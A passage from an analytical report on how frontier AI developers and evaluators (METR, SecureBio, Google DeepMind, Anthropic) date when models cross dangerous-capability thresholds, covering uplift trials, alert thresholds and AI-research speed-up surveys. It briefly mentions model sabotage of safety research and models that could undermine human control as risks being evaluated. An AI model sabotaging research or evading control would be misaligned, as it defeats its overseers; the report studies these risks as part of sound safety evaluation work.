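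Reflection's trial also used a different comparison, Kimi K3, so it could show whether Beam helped more than that model but not how much Beam helped compared with older tools. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by the AI evaluation group METR, has the same limit. It found a 1.8-fold speed-up from one Claude model to a newer one. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another substitute that OpenAI has tried, a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. The test is quick to repeat, but it has no human participants, so it cannot measure uplift.

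The forecasters expected a repeat of the Active Site trial in 2026 to produce similar results. After seeing the first trial's results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed. If they are right, another trial of the same size would probably be just as inconclusive.

### Which verdicts the interval permits

Suppose a policy said that a model crosses the threshold when it multiplies a novice's chance of success by at least k. A trial whose interval runs from l to u would then permit one of three verdicts:

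- below the threshold, if u < k;
- at or above the threshold, if l ≥ k;
- unable to rule it out, if l < k ≤ u.

For the three core tasks, l is 0.24 and u is 2.62. If k = 5, the verdict is "below", because the whole interval lies below 5. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine an uplift of this size, and the forecasters thought that finding it would roughly double the risk of a major human-caused outbreak. If k = 2, a stricter, invented cut-off, the trial cannot rule out a crossing, because 2 lies inside the interval. No cut-off above 1 would permit a verdict of "at or above".

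One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), gave a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. The 2025 trial's interval excludes that too, since its upper end was 6.9 points.

Developers have not said which of these cut-offs, if any, they mean by "significant" help, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. Statistical significance does not settle this, because it shows only that an effect is unlikely to be due to chance. A large enough trial could find a statistically significant improvement of 5%, which hardly anyone would consider dangerous.

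The combined analysis implies a roughly 7% chance that the true ratio is above 2, if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. That assumption closely reproduces the published 78%. In the earlier example, stronger safeguards became worthwhile at about 5%, so even this null result could justify them under the stricter cut-off.

### Why the result does not date a crossing

The first difficulty is delay. Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session, and a four-person team had spent more than a year preparing and running the trial. Four new frontier models launched during the trial, according to METR's account. Even without the preparation and analysis, eight weeks is too long for a normal release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that its testers got access to the model on 26 October and delivered their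 final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

Participants also switched freely between three companies' products, so the trial didn't test a single model. Claude models produced only about a quarter of the AI output. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. If the AI group had done much better, the trial would have shown that some model or combination of models had crossed the threshold, without showing which or when.

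The trial also differed from a real attack. The organisers made success easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the equipment and materials, simplifying some of the work and never asking anyone to join the tasks into one project. But participants could not practise outside the sessions or ask another person for help, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A determined attacker might spend more time and learn to use the models better. According to METR's account, nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

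The ratio may not apply outside the trial either. In the trial, 6.6% of novices succeeded without AI, but the chance that a novice could build a real weapon is presumably far lower. If AI helps mainly with a stage the organisers had already handled, such as obtaining materials, it could raise that chance more than fivefold without changing the trial's results.

### What a trial can exclude

Active Site argues that the result still gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is fair, and the result can set the earliest date in the bracket. If a policy set its threshold at fivefold uplift and the laboratory tasks were an acceptable stand-in, the trial would show that the models on sale on 26 June 2025 were below the threshold. Any crossing by a publicly available model would then have come after that date.

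The start of the trial is the right date to use because participants had little time with models released later. Using the publication date would wrongly exclude almost eight months of new models.

With a fivefold definition, the trial could shorten Anthropic's bracket, which ends with Claude Mythos Preview, from about fourteen months to about ten. The start would move from February 2025, when the company cleared Sonnet 3.7, to June. This assumes that Anthropic had no stronger model in-house and that participants used Claude enough for the result to apply to it. With a twofold definition, the bracket would not change.

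METR's account proposes running such trials about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of the cost is fixed, so testing an extra model would be fairly cheap. Regular trials would keep moving the left end forward for large effects, but they would be much slower to supply a right end. If the true effect were a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of the same size would have a 36% chance of detecting it, so the first positive result would take 2.8 trials on average. At two trials a year, that result would come about eleven months after the first trial that could have detected the effect, plus publication time.

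## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds: warnings set to sound before the threshold

Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. Google DeepMind handles the same uncertainty with a warning system. It sets an alert threshold below each of its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind looks more closely at how near the model is to the critical capability level. When it announced the system, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run its tests "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached".

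Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an alert for hacking in 2025, and Google later judged the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro to be still below the critical level. If that judgment is right, the alert came before the crossing. But the published dates confirm only 52 days of lead time, and Google changed the definition of the critical level between the alert and the later judgment.

### How early the alert should come

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, specified the margin between an alert and the critical level. Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It would design tests that a model was sure to pass before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level. Passing the tests would trigger the alert, though Google measured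 the margin in compute or time.

The margin matched the gap between tests for a good reason. Let E* be the effective compute at which a model reaches the critical level, and Eₐ the point at which it sets off the alert, with Eₐ ≤ E*/6. Suppose the last test, at E₀, produced no alert, so E₀ < Eₐ. The next test comes at 6E₀ at the latest, and

6E₀ < 6Eₐ ≤ E*.

The next test therefore always comes before the crossing. Repeating this argument shows that some test must fall between the alert point and the critical level, so the alert always comes first.

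The design doesn't guarantee much time. If Eₐ is exactly E*/6, the model might be tested just after it passes the alert point, with almost the whole sixfold margin left, or just before it reaches the critical level, with almost none left. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a sixfold increase takes just under ten months, so the warning could come anywhere from a few days to almost ten months before the critical level. If progress were twice as fast, the maximum would be about five months.

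The argument also holds only if Google can measure, in compute, how far a model is from the critical level. Anthropic had already found that it could not do this reliably for its own sixfold buffer. Google dropped both figures in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025).

| Version | When the alert should sound | Critical level for help with hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | before a model is within 6x effective compute or 3 months of fine-tuning | an amateur can carry out sophisticated, severe attacks |
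| 2.0, February 2025 | when a model may reach the level before the next tests | high-impact attacks cost a tenth as much or less, compared with using 2024's AI |
| 3.0, September 2025 | when a model may reach the level before the next risk assessment | enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with no generative AI |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "marginally earlier" than the critical level | unchanged |

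The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (3.1, 2026) ties the margin to the next full assessment. Google does this assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally, and repeats it for later versions only if they are substantially more capable. The margin is in principle a length of time, but nobody outside Google can say how long, because the timing of assessments depends on product launches.

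If the margin is smaller than the improvement from one assessment to the next, the alert may come too late. Suppose the margin is a twofold increase in effective compute and each newly assessed model is a sixfold step up from the last. If the critical level is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, on a logarithmic scale, the chance that Google assesses some model between the alert point and the critical level is

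ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 39%.

In the other 61% of cases, the first model to set off the alert has already crossed the threshold. These figures are invented, but they show why "marginally earlier" promises little unless the size of the step is also limited. Google allows itself to test more often or adjust the alert if progress makes the margin too thin.

If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google concludes that it is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google's response may include "updating the alert threshold". This is reasonable, because an alert that every new model triggers is useless. But if Google raised the threshold without publishing both the old and new values, outsiders could no longer compare a model that did not trigger the alert with a predecessor that did.

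Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels, which cover significant but less than severe harm. They exist for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misalignment, but not for hacking. Unlike an alert, a tracked level is itself a threshold, and reaching it triggers safeguards. The misalignment level applies when a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Whether a model has reached this level therefore depends partly on Google's evidence, and a better test could place the same model below it.

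### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google still had not published one. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The delay meant that people were using the model before outsiders could learn whether it had set off an alert.

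The Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of developers' safety tests reports that Google tested a model for two critical levels in hacking. The autonomy level concerned making attacks on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper, for example through full automation. The uplift level concerned help with high-impact attacks. Google found that the model had reached neither level but had crossed the alert threshold for uplift.

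Google took the uplift tests from its "key skills" benchmark, which covers reconnaissance, developing tools, using them and operational security (avoiding detection). To test autonomy, it mainly used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The exercises ranged from undergraduate to professional difficulty.

Testing skills separately suits an early warning because a model will probably master the parts of an attack before it can help someone with the whole. But the critical level was a tenfold fall in the cost of entire attacks. A model could do well on all four skills and barely change that cost if attackers spend most of their money on something else, such as keeping access to a network for months without being noticed. So although the alert was good evidence of hacking skill, it was much weaker evidence of how close the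 model was to the critical level.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold for hacking, but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policy documents. A second model reaching it adds little information, because once one model has passed a fixed threshold, every stronger model should pass it too. Only a new, higher alert threshold would show that the critical level was getting closer.

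In AI research, by contrast, there has been no alert, so there is no lead time to measure yet. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026, and its model card lists both critical levels for AI research as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. One level is a substantial acceleration of AI progress, and the other is full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the research process from end to end, though some components are becoming automated. FutureSearch judged Google to be well short even of the alerts, and put the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at roughly 31%.

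An alert for AI research may not give much notice. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lets the company base this alert on its own rate of progress instead of test scores. That is sensible, since Google's researchers try as hard as anyone to get useful work out of its models. But the critical level for acceleration is also defined by the rate of progress, so the alert would sound only after progress had already accelerated, though by less than the critical amount.

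The wording of that level also affects when a model crosses it. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while version 3.0 covers only one that "has been used" that way. A model that could accelerate AI development but that Google never used for it would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Google also removed its example of a substantial acceleration, which had been threefold for algorithmic progress in version 1.0 and twofold for AI progress in version 2.0.

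The verdicts on Argon may not apply to Google's best model. On 28 October, 15 days after Argon's release, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced Carbon as "our strongest model with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". Carbon became generally available on 10 November, and some version of it probably existed while Google was finishing its report on Argon. A "not reached" verdict on Argon can therefore set the left end of a bracket for Argon, but not safely for Google as a whole.

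### The lead time of the hacking alert

Let A be the date of the test that set off the alert. The lead time runs from A to the crossing date C, which must come after L, the date of the latest "not reached" verdict, so

lead time > L − A.

The lead time is right-censored for as long as Google declares the critical level unreached. Each new "not reached" result for Google's best model moves L forward and raises the lower bound, without showing when the crossing will come. If Google later declared the level reached after a test on date R, the lead time would also have an upper bound, R − A.

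Neither A nor L has a published date, but other documents narrow them down. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, said a technical report would follow, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, refers readers to that report. If the alert comes from the report, A is no later than 1 August 2025. For L, Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model than 3.1 Pro, under version 3.0 of the framework, which it published on 22 September 2025, so it presumably tested Gemini 3.1 Pro after that date.

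The latest possible A is 1 August and the earliest possible L is 22 September, so the gap is at least 52 days. If Google had already run the alert tests when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, the minimum rises to almost six months. The true gap is probably longer, because Google must have tested Gemini 3.1 Pro some time after it published the new version. Google could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the dates of its tests.

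The change of definition is a harder problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for a threshold defined as a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks, compared with using 2024's AI. The verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro was about a threshold defined as added harm at severe scale, compared with having no generative AI. The new baseline makes the threshold easier to reach, since all the help an attacker gets from AI now counts, but the requirement of severe harm may make it harder. Nobody can tell from the wording which effect is larger, so a model might have crossed the old threshold while remaining below the new one.

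Using a single definition of the level means discarding the verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That leaves only Google's verdict that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the old level when it set off the alert, so the lower bound on the lead time is zero.

### False alarm, long lead or missed crossing

An alert followed by repeated "not reached" verdicts has three possible explanations. The alert may have been a false alarm, set off by a test that had little to do with the critical level. It may have been a real warning that came long before a model would reach the threshold. Or a model may have crossed the threshold without Google's tests detecting it. In the first two cases, the models did not pose the danger the threshold describes, but in the third, users may have had a dangerous model for months without the required safeguards.

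"Not reached" verdicts alone are weak evidence of whether an alert was a false alarm or an early warning. Google's alert means only that a model "may" reach the critical level before the next assessment, and no single outcome can contradict that. Suppose a meaningful alert implied a 30% chance of a crossing in each assessment cycle, and a worthless one implied 2%. The probability of three "not reached" verdicts in a row would be 0.7³, or 34%, after a meaningful alert and 0.98³, or 94%, after a worthless one. Those verdicts would favour a false alarm by less than three to one. Eight in a row would favour it by about fifteen to one, but Google would probably have rewritten the definition again by then.

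Scores on a fixed set of tests would help more. If each new Gemini model solved more of the hardest hacking challenges and came closer to completing whole attacks, the better explanation would be that the alert sounded long before the threshold. If the models had mastered the separate skills but made no progress on whole attacks, the wrong test probably set off the alert. To get these scores, Google would have to keep running its old tests after adopting harder ones.

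A missed crossing is harder to rule out, because repeating a flawed test repeats its errors. Suppose a model has an even chance of being over the threshold, and the tests miss 30% of models that are over it but never flag one that is below. After one "not reached" verdict, the chance that the model is over the threshold falls from 50% to 23%. A second such verdict would lower it to about 8% if the new tests had independent flaws, but would leave it at 23% if they were the same tests with the same blind spots. These numbers are also invented, but they show why outside testing is more valuable than another round of Google's own.

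Google decides whether a model has reached a critical level, and it also has an incentive to conclude "not reached" because that verdict saves it work. Under the current framework, a model that has reached a critical level needs a safety case, a documented argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, before Google can release it widely. A model that has only set off an alert doesn't need one, though Google may still add safeguards early.

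Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score on an outside virology test is a reason to check for a missed crossing, but it is fairly weak evidence that one occurred. When SecureBio gave its virology quiz to an unreleased version of an OpenAI model, the model scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Of all the leading models SecureBio had evaluated, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously beaten every expert. Its result rules out a lack of expert knowledge as the explanation for a "below" verdict on biological weapons. But Google's critical level concerns what people with low to medium resources could do with the model, and the novices in the Active Site trial got stuck on practical work even with AI.

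The most direct check would be for Google to give Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro the best tools and prompting available in late 2026 and let outside experts test them on complete attacks against realistic networks. If either model succeeded, the original verdict was probably wrong, and L would have to move back. If both still failed, a missed crossing would become much less likely. Reports of real attacks could also reveal a missed crossing, but only if investigators could show that the attackers had used a Gemini model and could not have done the same damage without it.

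## Anthropic's AI research threshold, 2025 to 2026: a speed-up with no comparison group

Google has judged its AI research thresholds "not reached" every time. Anthropic has said the same about its own models since 2025, but with less confidence over time. By August 2026 it believed AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements from one model to the next.

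"Twice as fast" compares the pace of Anthropic's research with the pace its staff would have managed without AI, which nobody observes. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on staff opinion and its own judgement. Its verdicts can give an earliest possible date for the crossing, but not a latest one.

### From one junior researcher to the pace of the whole field

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but none for AI research. The company has since defined an AI research threshold in five different ways.

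| In force from | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | a model can significantly advance AI development |
| 31 March 2025 | two levels: a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher (AI R&D-4), or can dramatically accelerate effective scaling (AI R&D-5) |
| 24 February 2026 | a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 2 April 2026 | models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles compared with the rate expected without significant help from AI |
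| 8 July 2026 | as in April, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much |

The February 2026 rewrite raised the threshold from replacing an entry-level researcher to replacing the whole research staff. That is far harder, so a model could have crossed the old threshold long before the new one. In April, Anthropic changed the test from what a model could do to whether Anthropic would "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, so a new forecast alone could trigger the threshold.

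The July change is easiest to see in symbols. Let g be the actual rate of progress, g₀ the rate expected without significant help from AI, and h the fastest rate that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. All three are growth rates on a logarithmic scale, as in Anthropic's example of 9-fold and 81-fold growth. The numerical part of the April threshold was

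g ≥ 2g₀,

and in July it became

g ≥ 2 × max(g₀, h).

Suppose models used to improve 9-fold a year, and progress without AI would have slowed to 3-fold a year because the easy ideas had run out. If AI help kept progress at 9-fold, g would be twice g₀ but only equal to h, which would meet the April condition but not the July one.

Anthropic made the change with this kind of case in mind. It argued that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the trend may well continue without accelerating. It wants the threshold to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", which is a sensible aim. The July wording is also more practical because, when h is larger than g₀, the numerical test compares two rates that Anthropic has observed. But the July crossing can never come earlier than the April one, and in the example it might never come.

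### Nobody runs the second arm

To measure g₀ directly, Anthropic would need a second company with the same staff, computers and ideas but no AI. Comparing this year with an earlier one is a poor substitute, because Anthropic has also hired people and bought more computing power since then. Its policy therefore has a condition on the cause of a doubling as well as its size.

Knowing how much time AI saves each researcher would not show how much it speeds up progress either, because experiments also need computing power, and faster researchers may wait longer for it. As an invented example, if the rate of progress were proportional to the square root of researchers' productivity, doubling productivity would speed up progress by a factor of 1.41, and productivity would have to quadruple for the rate of progress to double.

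METR has tried to provide a comparison group for software development, which is a large part of AI research. For a randomised trial published in July 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%.

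So they felt they were working 1.25 times as fast when they were actually working about 0.84 times as fast, which means they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. They were judging their own work on familiar projects, which is also what Anthropic asks its staff to do.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and in February 2026 it reported that the comparison had become unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who joined. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

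When developers hold back tasks, the trial probably misses part of the speed-up. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the second kind, the trial finds no effect, although AI has cut the total time by a quarter. The favourable end of the returning developers' interval is 38% less time, which corresponds to working 1.6 times as fast. Taken at face value, this rules out a doubling, but the bound is unreliable when the tasks AI speeds up most are missing.

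The comparison will probably get harder to run as models approach the threshold, because the more AI helps, the fewer people will agree to work without it.

### Opus 4: a fairly easy verdict

Anthropic's early verdicts did not need such a fine comparison. Anthropic (2025) stated in its Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report that Claude Opus 4 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It wrote the report as practice for models that would cross the threshold, because its policy would then require it to make a case that it had the risks of sabotage under control. Sabotage here means harmful action by the model itself, such as tampering with safety research.

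Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, even in small software projects, where Anthropic had tried hardest to bring out its abilities. An entry-level researcher handles projects lasting weeks, so these errors are good evidence that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic gave METR further evidence on the threshold but did not publish it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) addressed Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible.

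The pilot report mostly used evidence from up to 20 August, but Anthropic did not finalise it until 26 October. By then the company had two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover.

### Opus 4.6: the tests run out

By February 2026, ruling out AI R&D-4 had become much harder because Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to do so. Researchers call such tests saturated, meaning that models score so well on them that a pass no longer separates a model near the threshold from one far below it.

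| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100-fold; 300-fold represents about 40 hours of expert work | 190-fold with standard tools, 427-fold with experimental ones |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 66% |
| Hard software repairs, from an easier set of tests | 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 of 45 |

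The results do not fit on a single scale of difficulty. Opus 4.6 narrowly missed the mark on software repairs, which belong to a lower checkpoint, yet it far exceeded the mark for speeding up model training. The first row also shows that results depend on elicitation. With different tools, the same model more than doubled its best result, which Anthropic took as a sign that its tools were limiting some abilities more than the model was.

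Anthropic therefore based its verdict mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, within three months, better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on its own) could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It concluded that they had been judging a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

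There were good reasons to question some of those five answers. Several of the five respondents had also said that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic also had some evidence from real work, where Opus 4.6 failed at a significant number of tasks that a junior researcher would have found easy. Staff complained that it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases.

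The same survey asked how much more productive Opus 4.6 made people. Answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, which is a doubling. If the staff overestimated by a factor of 1.5, as METR's developers did, the true median would be about 1.3 times normal productivity. Under the invented square-root rule, even a true doubling of productivity would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.41. There is no particular reason to think either correction is right, but the gap between 1.3 and 2 makes the survey weak evidence about a threshold set at a factor of two.

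The answers cannot show a trend either. Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on heavy users of its models, while this one deliberately included a wider range of staff, so the lower estimates may reflect who answered.

Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought models would very likely cross it in the near future. It also prepared a full *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, as its policy would have required for a model over the threshold. Like the safeguards on Opus 4, this was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't establish when a model crosses the threshold.

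### METR's objections

Later that month, in its first company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in AI or other key fields, and was not very close to doing so. It considered this enough to treat the risk as low for the time being. The main evidence was again the survey of 16 people.

METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR had four main objections.

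- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who saw a 45% chance of a drop-in replacement within three months would have given the same answer as someone who saw none.
- METR's own trials had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work, let alone what a new model might do with better tools.
- Ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. If AI ran all the engineering and experiments while humans chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.
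- Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for automation in other dangerous fields without arguing for it. METR thought the assumption was probably right.

The third objection matters most for dating the crossing. Anthropic adopted the threshold of two years' progress in one that same month, but the survey asked about replacing a junior researcher. A "no" to that question is decent evidence against full automation, because a model that cannot replace the most junior staff cannot replace everyone. It is much weaker evidence against a doubling of the pace of progress, which could happen if AI did most of every researcher's work without replacing any of them.

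METR also had smaller complaints about the survey. Staff could see from its title and opening line that it was for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have nudged them towards more reassuring answers, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. The group of 16 was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all had said no, up to 17% of the staff might still have said yes, at 95% confidence.

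Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky field. It agreed that the model was not close to full automation, but was uncertain whether this was enough to call the risk low. So METR accepted a "below" verdict on the full-automation version of the threshold, but did not accept that the verdict carried over to acceleration.

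### Two versions of the review

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original covered the risk report as it then stood, and the updated one assumed corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended that readers use the original.

The main difference concerns one of the five people whom Anthropic had contacted, who never directly said that the threshold was unmet. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had still counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not answer the question. METR dropped this objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the count. It also dropped a minor objection, that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the scaffolding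 improvements the survey had asked about.

These corrections address the complaints about presentation. The updated version keeps the objections to the answer options and to the neglect of acceleration, the doubts about people's ability to judge, and METR's overall conclusion. METR recommended a larger, more neutrally worded survey with an option such as "below 1%". It also recommended using earlier signs of a speed-up, such as measures of algorithmic efficiency over time.

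Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review, which is a weakness. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to limit this right to redactions. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished survey questions and monitoring results, and METR could not have found several of the flaws without them.

### August 2026: faster, but not twice as fast

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered its models and activities up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and judged that the threshold had not been crossed.

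By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. Even so, the speed-up in research could still have been less than a doubling. Suppose writing code used to take 40% of a researcher's time and AI reduced this to nothing. The rest of the work would still take 60% of the original time, so the researcher would work 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast.

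Anthropic was less sure of this verdict than of earlier ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic was referring to Model 2, which it was using internally and had no plans to release.

Anthropic did have one newer test on which models still scored well below the maximum. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes CoBench, which asks models to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Claude Mythos Preview 54.8% and the newer Claude Mythos 5 50.3%.

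This is better evidence than the survey, because the problems are real and the answers are known. But it bears mainly on whether a model could replace the staff, and hardly at all on whether progress has doubled. Anthropic had also removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowers that model's score more than the others' and may exaggerate Model 2's lead over it.

Anthropic measured the pace of progress with an index that combines many tests into one score. According to Mowshowitz, the Opus models lay on the existing trend, while the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic believed that help from AI had not caused the jump. That may well be right, but confirming it would take a comparison group. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the trend with how much AI seemed to be helping, and wondered, without much conviction, whether progress was also getting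 harder. If so, AI would be making up for a slowdown. Anthropic had excluded that case from the threshold on 8 July, a week before the end of the period covered by the report.

Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The July change probably did not alter this verdict, although its timing gives reason to suspect such a rewrite. Anthropic estimated that research was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which is below both the April and July thresholds.

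Anthropic also described the doubling as a potential early warning. It most fears AI progress that feeds on itself and produces something like a thousandfold to ten-billionfold effective scale-up within a year. If 9-fold growth is normal for a year, a thousandfold scale-up is about 3.1 years of normal progress, and a ten-billionfold one is about 10.5. The threshold is two years of progress in one, so the lower end of that range is not far beyond it. If progress were already accelerating, the warning might come only shortly before such a scale-up.

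### A bracket with only a left end

None of these verdicts is "at or above", so the crossing date is right-censored under every definition. The earliest possible crossing date depends on whose evidence one accepts.

| Threshold | Evidence accepted | Crossing came after |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing an entry-level researcher | Opus 4's errors on longer tasks | May 2025 |
| | Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 | early February 2026 |
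| Replacing the whole research staff | METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 | early February 2026 |
| | Anthropic's August verdict | mid-July 2026 |
| Doubling the rate of progress | METR's first trial | early 2025 |
| | Anthropic's August estimate | mid-July 2026 |

The two dates for a doubling are more than a year apart. METR's first trial supports the earlier date because every value in its interval is a slowdown, but only if work on open-source software is an acceptable stand-in for AI research. The later date depends on Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up. The developers' impressions were wrong by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's estimate could be wrong by that much in either direction, it would have to be below 1.33 to rule out a true value of 2. A hypothetical estimate of 1.6 would leave a range from about 1.1 to 2.4, so a doubling could not be ruled out.

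Mid-July 2026 is most convincing as a left end for replacing the whole staff. Anthropic's verdict covered Model 2, so it did not leave out a stronger model in use inside the company, as Google's verdict on Gemini 4 Argon may have done. The CoBench results are also consistent with the staff's experience. It is safer to say that Anthropic thought a doubling unlikely in July 2026 than to treat that month as a firm left end for it.

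The left end of the interval for the entry-level researcher threshold may never move again. Anthropic retired that definition within weeks of calling Opus 4.6 a "gray zone" case and predicting that a model would soon cross the threshold. If a later model did cross it, Anthropic no longer has a policy reason to find out when.

The bracket for the doubling would have a right end only if Anthropic declared that the doubling had happened. The February 2026 policy called for a risk report every three to six months, so the report after August's is due by mid-February 2027. If that report covered events up to mid-January and Anthropic declared a doubling in it, the bracket would be about six months wide, provided the July 2026 verdict was correct. Anthropic would still have to decide whether AI had caused the doubling, and, as with the Mythos jump, it would have no control group.

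## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: one model, several thresholds and several dates

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic has reworded several times, but none for hacking. Yet hacking ability was the main reason Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. It gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

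The policy had no hacking threshold, so there is no date on which the model crossed one. Under another company's definition, the date depends on the exact ability, the version of the model, and whether the question is about Anthropic, the whole field or the public.

### What Anthropic announced

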